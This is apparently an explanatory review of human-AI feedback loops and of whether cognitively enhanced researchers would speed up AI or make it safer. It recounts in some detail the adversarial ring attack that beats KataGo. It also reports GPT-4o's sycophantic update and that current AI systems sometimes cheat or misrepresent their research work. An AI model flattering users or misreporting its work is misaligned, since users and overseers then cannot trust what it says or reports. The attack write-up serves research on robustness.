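In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then capture the whole ring. This worked in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before it lost the ring.

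One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the game records and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people then used the trick against several more programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one retrained version of KataGo running at a modest search setting. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching more deeply.

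*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers also added positions that online players had found. People had learned a strategy from a program and worked out variations on it, and those variations changed what the next program trained on. This feedback loop was real but very small, since games of this kind made up only a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play.

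The defences have not held. Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which it could beat every earlier attacker. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, and it won 81 per cent of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people see as similar and can easily defend against. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because it gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. If so, a program trained this way can become far stronger than any human and still miss something an amateur would see.

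*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) describes the history of Go as a chain of adaptations, from AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee, to Lee's 78th move in the game he won, to the later exploit. This account, presented as a thought experiment, makes the events look more closely connected than they were. DeepMind had frozen AlphaGo before the match, so it didn't learn from Lee's move, and people used the later exploit against other programs.

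### Feedback through words, clicks and ratings

Outside games, people mostly influence AI through what they write, click on and rate. Dino Pedreschi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, define coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender system, which chooses what to show people on a shopping or video site. A user's choices become training data, the updated system shows her different things, and these affect what she chooses next.

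This loop is complete and can run many times a day. It is harder to say how much the user has changed. She may watch more cookery videos because she has come to like them, or only because the site offers her more. The company that runs the site holds most of the data that could show which is true.

Developers of language models also ask people directly for their preferences. In the usual method, raters see two answers and pick the better one. The developers give each answer a score *r*, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

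1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should beat it about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers.

Whatever raters like, including flattery, will influence the next model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model agreed with users too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the signal that had limited this behavior. The episode shows how users' preferences can influence an AI, but there is no evidence that AI had changed those preferences.

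AI has changed what some paid contributors produce. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues hired people online to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of them used a language model. A developer who trained a model on those summaries would be training it partly on the output of an earlier AI.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reproduced much of the feedback loop between people and AI in the laboratory. They asked 50 people whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People answered "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers classified the faces as sad about 65 per cent of the time.

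A program trained to match people's answers can exaggerate their bias. Suppose that people can't tell whether some sets are happy or sad, and they call 53 per cent of them sad. A program that randomly calls 53 per cent of them sad will match people's answers about 50 per cent of the time, but one that always answers "sad" will match 53 per cent of the time. Training rewards matches, so it favours the more biased program.

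Glickman and Sharot then showed the network's answers to new participants, whose share of "sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 per cent. People who saw other people's answers did not shift this way. In a different task, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. The experiment covers the path from people to AI and back to people, but it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing, because Glickman and Sharot didn't train another network on the new participants' answers.

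Hiromu Yakura and colleagues looked for a similar influence on speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), analysing hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, which would make this weaker evidence that people had changed how they talk. Developers can train new models on transcripts of such talks, but nobody has measured how much this affects the models.

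### Training AI on AI output

If people increasingly publish text that AI has written, developers may end up training each model on the output of earlier ones. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that this can ruin a model, an effect known as model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models got worse, and by the ninth generation, one responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round.

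When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and the next model trains on a thousand sentences from the last one. The chance that the phrase is missing from all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, the next model cannot learn it from that data. Each model also adds its own small errors, and later models learn those too.

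Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared two policies in a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

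times the original, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This holds even though real data make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language models and image generators also found that accumulating data prevented collapse.

Checking the output helps as well. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that discarding poor examples can prevent collapse even when the checker makes mistakes. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving, because the rules of Go determine who won each one. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a good essay. The ring trick shows that a program can still train on too narrow a range of positions even when every game is scored correctly.

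Model collapse is therefore most likely when developers replace real data with synthetic data and don't check it. They have good reasons to avoid both mistakes, and AI systems have kept improving as AI-written text has spread across the web. A gradual loss of rare facts and unusual styles would be harder to notice, because most tests measure average performance on common tasks.

### Two models of the circuit

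Nobody has measured a whole circuit among people who use language models, but researchers have begun to write equations for one. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use three variables: human cognitive ability *H*, the quality of the available data *Q*, and the capability of AI models *M*. The amount of cognitive offloading, *u*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Ability changes at the rate

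d*H*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*

People gain ability at the rate *a* when they think for themselves and lose it in proportion to how much thinking they offload. They also get some outside help, such as education, through *r*. Data quality rises with human ability and falls as AI-generated content increases. Model capability rises with data quality and falls as synthetic material enters the training data.

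Ability settles where its rate of change is zero, at (*a*(1 − *u*) + *r*)/*bu*. With illustrative values of 1 for *a* and *b* and zero for *r*, people who offload a fifth of their thinking settle at 4 units of ability, and people who offload four-fifths settle at 0.25.

Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. With little offloading, people, data and AI improve together. With moderate offloading and some outside correction, all three settle at a steady level. With heavy offloading, human ability and data quality fall, and AI settles into a narrow range of output. Wu and colleagues chose every parameter for illustration and don't claim to have measured any.

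The printed equations don't fully support this account. Model capability doesn't appear in the equation for human ability, so people change in the same way however good the AI is, and the feedback loop is incomplete. The equations also don't produce the critical level of offloading at which Wu and colleagues report that the system switches from improvement to decline. For any fixed *u* above zero, they have a single resting point, which is always stable. In the simulation, the reported threshold marks a steep part of a smooth decline.

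The equations also imply that better model design can't raise AI's final capability. In them, a more capable model produces more AI content, which lowers the quality of the data until capability falls back to where it would have been anyway. This doesn't fit the history of AI, in which better designs have brought lasting gains.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, do close the circuit. They divide human ability into fluid intelligence *X*, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence *Y*, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Each supports the other, since reasoning helps people learn and knowledge helps them reason. AI can strengthen or weaken these links. For fluid intelligence, the equation is

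d*X*/d*t* = *μ* + (*β* + *ω*₁*h*)*X* + (*γ* + *ω*₂*h*)*Y*

Here *μ* is a constant input, *β* is negative and pulls fluid intelligence back down, and *γ* is the support it gets from knowledge. The two *ω* terms are the largest changes AI could make to *β* and *γ*, and either can be positive or negative. The factor *h* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on *R*, AI's capability relative to people's:

*h* = *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1)

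Jolakoski and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate *R* at 0.54, which makes *h* only 0.08. If AI matched people, *h* would be 0.5. A second equation, built the same way, describes crystallised intelligence.

People affect AI by setting its maximum capability, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of *X* and *Y*. More able people therefore allow more capable AI. But AI's effect on people depends on its capability relative to theirs, so if both improve in step, the effect stays about the same.

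Suppose AI makes fluid intelligence (reasoning ability) harder to maintain but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, both reasoning and knowledge end up lower than they would without AI. If the benefit is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. Above that, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough to raise both. In one such case, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2 on an IQ-like scale. Under the model's weights, these gains raise the maximum capability of AI from about 52 to 56, where 100 represents a well-educated adult.

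If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears and ability keeps falling. In another regime, reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years. Fluid intelligence would range from about 9 to 43, which is implausibly low for a whole population on a scale with an average of 100. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle as a structural possibility, and it is little cause for concern.

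Jolakoski and colleagues varied the *ω* values without fitting them to data, so we can't tell from the model which outcome is likely. They assumed the shape of *h*, and they chose the weights linking people to AI to match one set of benchmark scores. Without AI, the human side of the model follows the general pattern of ageing, but they chose its coefficients only as an illustration. The analysis stops where AI reaches the level of a well-educated adult, so it doesn't cover what happens once AI is well ahead of people.

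### When people choose how much to use AI

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people choose whether to work alone or with AI, whereas the two models above treat reliance on AI as something that happens to them. The benefit of working alone increases with a person's skill. The benefit of working with AI is the same for everyone, but it falls as more people use AI, because their work becomes more alike. People tend to copy those who are doing better. Their unaided skill grows while they work alone and shrinks while they use AI.

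Under some conditions, a population can settle into either of two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill. In a simplified model, where fully skilled unaided work has a payoff of 1, people switch to heavy use when the basic payoff from AI rises above about 0.92. They don't switch back until that payoff falls below about 0.33, because by then most of them have lost the skills that made working alone worthwhile.

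This trap is smaller when the model tracks each person's skill separately. People who work alone stay skilled even if the average person doesn't, so they continue to benefit from working alone. When skills and habits change at about the same rate, the two thresholds move to about 0.96 and 0.79. But the population can then split into experts and people who depend on AI, which an average would hide. Less obviously, more varied AI output makes heavy use harder to reverse, because it reduces the penalty for everyone using the same tools.

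| Model | How AI changes people | How people change AI | Basis in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Offloading lowers ability, whatever AI's capability | Through the quality of training data | None |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | AI alters the links between reasoning and knowledge | Human ability helps set AI's maximum capability | General pattern of ageing; one set of AI benchmark scores |
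| Frigerio and colleagues | AI use erodes unaided skill | Not at all | Studies suggesting that unused skills halve in weeks to months |

Frigerio and colleagues hold the AI's performance fixed, so their model covers only the human side. It is still the easiest of the three models to test, because it predicts the skill gap between AI users and other people from how quickly skills fade and how long people stick with one way of working. Researchers could measure all of these by following a group of workers for a year or two. Most of the skill-loss trials described earlier were too short to measure them.

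All three models represent people as users of AI or as sources of data. None includes the researchers who design AI, although Hsu's loop depends on their ability. A change in a few thousand researchers would hardly affect the training data, but it could affect the algorithms, the experiments and the choice of what to build.

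## Whether enhanced designers would speed up AI

In his Nautilus essay, Hsu used the early history of computing as evidence that a few researchers can change a whole field. He credited "a handful of geniuses" with leading the computer revolution and singled out Alan Turing and John von Neumann. In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation by following instructions on a tape. In 1945, von Neumann wrote a report on the EDVAC, a computer that would keep its program in the same memory as its data, as nearly all computers have done since. Hsu expected smarter designers to build smarter machines in the same way.

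### Whether computing needed its geniuses

Other people had similar ideas at about the same time. A few months before Turing, Alonzo Church published an answer to the problem that had led Turing to his machine, and Emil Post described a very similar machine in 1936. Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer working in Berlin by 1941. Von Neumann's report drew on discussions with J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers who led the EDVAC project, and historians still disagree about how much of the design was his. Polish mathematicians had been reading German Enigma messages since the early 1930s, and Bletchley Park employed thousands of people by the end of the war, so many others contributed to the codebreaking that Hsu credits to Turing.

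Simultaneous discovery is common. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Computers would therefore probably have arrived without Turing or von Neumann, but perhaps some years later, and such a delay matters when the question is how fast AI will improve. The sociologist Robert Merton found that about 30 other scientists had, between them, independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius is somebody who does alone what would otherwise take many people.

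Deaths provide a better test than anecdotes, because they remove a star from a field more or less at random. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. But a later study by Azoulay's group found that after a star died, outsiders published more in the star's field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Stars seem to help their collaborators while discouraging potential rivals, so losing one harms the field less than it harms those collaborators.

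AI research now also needs far more people and money than Turing's paper did. Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Companies then needed thousands of expensive chips to find out how capable models built on it could become.

### How many more exceptional people

A small average gain can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. Suppose IQ scores follow the bell curve exactly. A score of 160 is 4 SD above the mean, and about 0.003 per cent of people exceed it. If 1 per cent of the population gains 15 points, 160 is only 3 SD above that group's new mean, and 0.135 per cent of the group exceeds it. That is about 43 times as many as before. The number in the whole population changes by a factor of

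0.99 + 0.01 × 43 ≈ 1.42

so it rises by 42 per cent. In a population of a billion, about 13,000 people would join the 32,000 who already scored above 160.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos with a current score would add 3.6 points. With that gain, the group would have only 2.7 times as many people above 160, and the whole population 1.7 per cent more. The result also depends on who uses the technology. If the 1 per cent already averaged 115, with the same spread, a further 15 points would multiply the number of people above 160 in the whole population by nearly eight.

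This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve even at the far end of the scale, where there are too few people to check. If very high scores are more common than the curve predicts, enhancement adds proportionally less. For example, if the number of people falls only tenfold between 145 and 160, instead of 43-fold, enhancement would raise the total above 160 by 9 per cent rather than 42. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or how much better at research a person who scores 160 is than one who scores 145.

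### What very able children go on to do

Long-term studies of gifted children offer some evidence on that last point. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gave children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance test and has followed the high scorers ever since. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematics. By about age 50, they had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, and 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

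In a 2008 paper, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people in the top 1 per cent of ability who had reached the same level of education, and found that those with higher childhood scores had more publications and patents. This is evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120.

But childhood scores are a poor way to pick out individual geniuses. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children, mostly for their high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize in science, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who as boys had scored too low for the study, each won one in physics.

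It is also hard to tell how much of the difference in output was caused by ability. A child who scores very highly at 12 may also have keen parents, a good school and an unusual interest in mathematics, which an embryo test wouldn't supply. Alexander Bell and colleagues found in 2019 that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes, and that differences in early mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap. High scorers may also publish more partly because they win the best research jobs, and making everybody cleverer would not create more of those jobs.

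### How research effort becomes progress

Even if enhancement produced more able researchers, AI wouldn't necessarily improve in proportion. Economists often use an equation like the one that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies:

rate of progress = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of existing algorithms, *F* is effective research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were one half, doubling the effort would speed up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent *φ* is below 1 if each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

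Ideas seem to get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hsu had a more specific worry, quoting Noam Chomsky's 1983 suggestion that physics and mathematics might be reaching the genetic limits of human intelligence, since the brightest students were moving to biology. If Chomsky was right, adding researchers with ordinary human abilities would help much less than having more capable ones.

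The standard equation leaves this possibility out because it counts researchers in interchangeable units. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out an implication he finds implausible: enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The value of enhanced designers depends heavily on this assumption. Tadepalli estimates that the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.3-fold a year. If ability and numbers are interchangeable, a group of enhanced designers who raised a company's total effort by 10 per cent would be worth about six weeks of hiring at that rate. If some problems need a researcher like Radford, the same group could be worth much more, and hiring couldn't replace them.

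Researchers have tried to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, a number called *r*. Tadepalli lists central estimates from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models, most with wide ranges. When *r* is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress can accelerate, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Better software doesn't increase the number of enhanced people. With a high *r*, each cohort of them would improve software more, but the next cohort would still have to grow up before contributing.

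### Talent and computing power

Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, perhaps because clever researchers can design experiments that need less compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits the gains from adding more of the other.

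The table applies the formula Whitfill and Wu use for research effort, assuming that talent and compute start out equally important and that compute stays fixed.

| *σ* | Effort with twice the talent | Effort with 100 times the talent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | about 35 times |

The value of *σ* is crucial for forecasting what millions of AI researchers would do. Unless *σ* is close to zero, it matters much less for forecasting the effect of enhanced people, who would probably bring a modest increase in talent.

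Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes talent and compute strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra talent is useless without extra experiments.

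The data aren't enough to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. When they calculated the price of compute differently in one check, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption.

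*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of the evidence, reaches no firmer conclusion. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Better designers might be especially useful for improving this ability to learn from small experiments. If they could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model but hold it constant, so their near-zero estimate doesn't rule out large gains from people who choose experiments better.

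### Scaling and exploratory research

Enhanced designers might also speed up some kinds of AI research more than others. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (his term for cognitive enhancement), distinguishes "Red" research from "Blue". Red research uses large training runs to scale up ideas that already work, while Blue research looks for new ideas. The two are opposite ends of a spectrum, and he admits the division is rough.

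He expects enhancement to speed up exploratory research more directly than scaling, because the main obstacle in exploratory research is difficult ideas. Scaling depends more on money, chips and routine work, which a cleverer researcher can't do much about. He adds that very able people may enjoy the technical puzzles of exploratory work, and that its loosely connected small groups could gain a lot once they start building on each other's results. Governments would also find exploratory research harder to regulate than scaling, since people can do much of it on ordinary computers.

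Enhancement could still help scaling indirectly. Scaling work offers money and status, and the companies that do it are well placed to recruit enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen notes that able people already choose this work despite public warnings about its dangers. Companies might also hurry to build AGI before enhanced competitors grow up, which could speed up AI before any enhanced designer starts work.

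In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argued that enhancement would reduce the risk from AGI. He wrote the second part to collect the best reasons for doubting this, and he says he doesn't believe many of them as stated. His argument about exploratory research is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what limits each kind of work, without measurements. The two kinds also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, so an exploratory idea may have little effect until somebody pays to scale it up. Whether safety research would gain as much as either kind is a separate question.

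### How much of the research AI already does

All this assumes that people will still be doing the research. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025.

Anthropic also publishes a measure that covers more of its research than code. It divided its research and development on models into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In August 2026, it reported that Claude carried out 26 per cent of the work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

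OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, can do clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed somebody to intervene. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures how much OpenAI uses the models rather than how much research they produce.

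Staff surveys are meant to measure the effect on output more directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends asking researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task and comparing the answers across teams to see which areas of research benefit most. But self-reports can be badly wrong. METR found that developers who had been slowed down by AI believed it had sped them up.

Cunningham and colleagues used one such survey to check whether AI was improving fast enough to keep accelerating its own progress. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or compute if

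(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research at about 1, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was very likely an overestimate, but they spread it over the 16 points by which Claude had improved since February 2025. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent a point, which is well below the 15 per cent needed. They warn that the calculation is very rough and that the gain per point is probably rising.

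AI still fails at some research tasks people can do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 can't solve some debugging problems experienced OpenAI researchers have solved, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

The newest evidence concerns judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same compute and time limits, and the best attempt set the standard for that problem.

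The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much. This compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

These problems suited AI because feedback was quick and success was easy to measure. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments, although researchers normally can. *TasteVal* also assigned the problems, so it didn't test who is better at deciding what to work on. But choosing experiments well is one of the main ways enhanced designers could make up for a shortage of compute, and AI is already at least competitive with experts at it.

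### What human talent is worth as AI improves

It might seem that if AI does 90 per cent of the research, human ability matters only a tenth as much. Tadepalli's model implies something quite different. It treats research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, total research effort can't exceed

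*L*/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *L* is human research effort and *σ* now measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, the limit is about 6 times *L* when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times *L* when it can do 90 per cent. In both cases, people who are 10 per cent more effective raise the limit by 10 per cent. Better people would therefore be worth more in absolute terms as AI took over more of the work, as long as the tasks left to them still needed ability. Choosing research goals might, but signing off safety paperwork probably wouldn't.

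Once AI can do nearly all research tasks, human researchers only add to a pool of labour that is mostly AI, so enhancing them speeds up research very little. If AI supplies 99 times as much research effort as people and can do at least 99 per cent of the tasks, making every human researcher 10 per cent more effective raises the total by 0.1 per cent. Enhanced designers could therefore speed up AI considerably if they started work before AI reached this stage, but would make almost no difference if they arrived a few years later.

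## Whether enhanced designers would build safer AI

Enhanced designers might speed up alignment research as well as capabilities research, but speeding up both doesn't by itself make AI safer. Safety depends on whether people know how to control AGI by the time somebody builds it, and that depends on how much enhancement helps each kind of research.

### Comparing two speed-ups

Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers need 10 years to build AGI and 30 years to learn how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles the speed of both kinds of research, AGI takes 5 years and safety takes 15. The gap shrinks from 20 years to 10, but AGI still arrives before researchers know how to make it safe.

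If capabilities research becomes *a* times as fast and safety research *b* times as fast, safety comes first only when

30/*b* < 10/*a*, which means *b*/*a* > 3

So safety has to speed up more than three times as much as capabilities.

| Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Years to AGI | Years to safety | Safety work done when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 30 | One third |
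| 2 times | 2 times | 5 | 15 | One third |
| 2 times | 4 times | 5 | 7.5 | Two thirds |
| 2 times | 8 times | 5 | 3.75 | All |

The condition is harder to meet if enhancement comes late. After five years without enhancement, five years of capabilities work and 25 years of safety work remain, so enhancement would have to speed up safety work more than five times as much as capabilities work.

If an incomplete solution to AI safety is useless, finishing two thirds of the work is no better than finishing one third. But if each piece of safety research makes a disaster less likely, enhancement has some value whenever it helps safety more than capabilities, even if the safety work isn't finished first.

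In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a device that accelerates everything equally. It would change only the dates of events, so anyone who thinks that enhancement makes AI safer has to show that enhancement speeds up some things more than others. One advantage of reaching AGI sooner would be less time exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Bostrom thought those dangers were low enough that a decade's delay would add little risk. If they carried a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, ten extra years would add about 1 percentage point.

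Not everybody who worried about AI favoured enhancement. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, notes that Luke Muehlhauser expected cognitive enhancement to do harm. He relied largely on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that economic growth increases the risk from AI. Yudkowsky thought work on building AGI was easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so more resources would speed up the building more than the safety work. Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known supporters of enhancement, on the condition that AI development stops first.

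### Problems that allow no second try

Bostrom gave two reasons to expect enhancement to help AI safety more than AI capability. First, researchers can make AI more capable largely by trial and error, but they may not survive a failed attempt to control a superintelligence. They would have to solve that problem through foresight and theory, where extra time is a poor substitute for ability. Second, he thought more able people would be more likely to recognize the danger. He tentatively concluded that enhancement was desirable.

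He gave an example in which enhancement would do harm. If countries had to learn to live peacefully before somebody invented a terrible weapon, and only long experience could teach them, cleverer scientists would just bring the weapon sooner. A university seminar's outline of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, adds that enhancement is itself a possible route to superintelligence and its dangers.

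Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* makes a similar case about foresight, arguing that extra intelligence should help careful AI builders more than careless ones because good outcomes are usually harder to bring about than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, somebody who doesn't care about the result can keep trying to build AGI until it works, whereas somebody who wants safe AGI may get only one attempt.

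His *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains the best reply to this. Capabilities researchers can see what current systems fail to do, try a fix and quickly find out whether it works. A new training method may also improve many different designs and lead to other ideas. In his view, the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Alignment ideas often rule out an approach instead of providing one, and each researcher has to understand many of these results before making progress, which makes the work harder to divide among people. Even if hard thinking is exactly what alignment needs, it may produce less progress there than elsewhere.

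Much current alignment research consists of experiments on language models, so it resembles capabilities research more than Bostrom expected. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can learn about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones. If they can, they can correct their mistakes as they go and depend less on brilliance. Otherwise, foresight matters as much as Bostrom thought, but theories are hard to check.

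A short calculation shows what the parts of safety research that don't depend on ability could do to the gain. Suppose enhancement speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is 60 per cent and *s* is 4, the work as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the other 40 per cent would limit the gain to 2.5 times. In the invented example, even that gain wouldn't be enough for safety research to finish first, even if capabilities research didn't speed up at all. Running long experiments and persuading companies to adopt a method could easily take up 40 per cent of the work.

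Enhanced people may still help with work that is hard to divide. If each step depends on the one before, hiring more researchers won't help much, but a more able researcher might get through each step faster. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment would gain most from a few extremely able people, while capabilities research would also gain from many moderately able ones.

Suppose safety research advances in proportion to the number of people with IQs above 160, and capabilities research in proportion to the number above 130. If 1 per cent of the population gains 15 points, the earlier calculation gives 42 per cent more people above 160 but only 6 per cent more above 130. Safety research then speeds up 1.34 times as much as capabilities research, far short of the factor of three needed. About 8 per cent of the population would have to gain 15 points to reach three. If returns diminish so much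 that doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41 per cent, even giving everybody 15 points wouldn't be enough. The real numbers could be quite different, but a modest advantage for safety isn't enough when safety starts far behind.

### Knowing when a solution works

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hope that enhancement would improve the quality of research, which a count of researchers doesn't measure. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people today are nowhere near solving alignment and couldn't reliably tell if they had solved it. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had learned to make gold. In principle, knowing how to make gold should feel different from only thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference.

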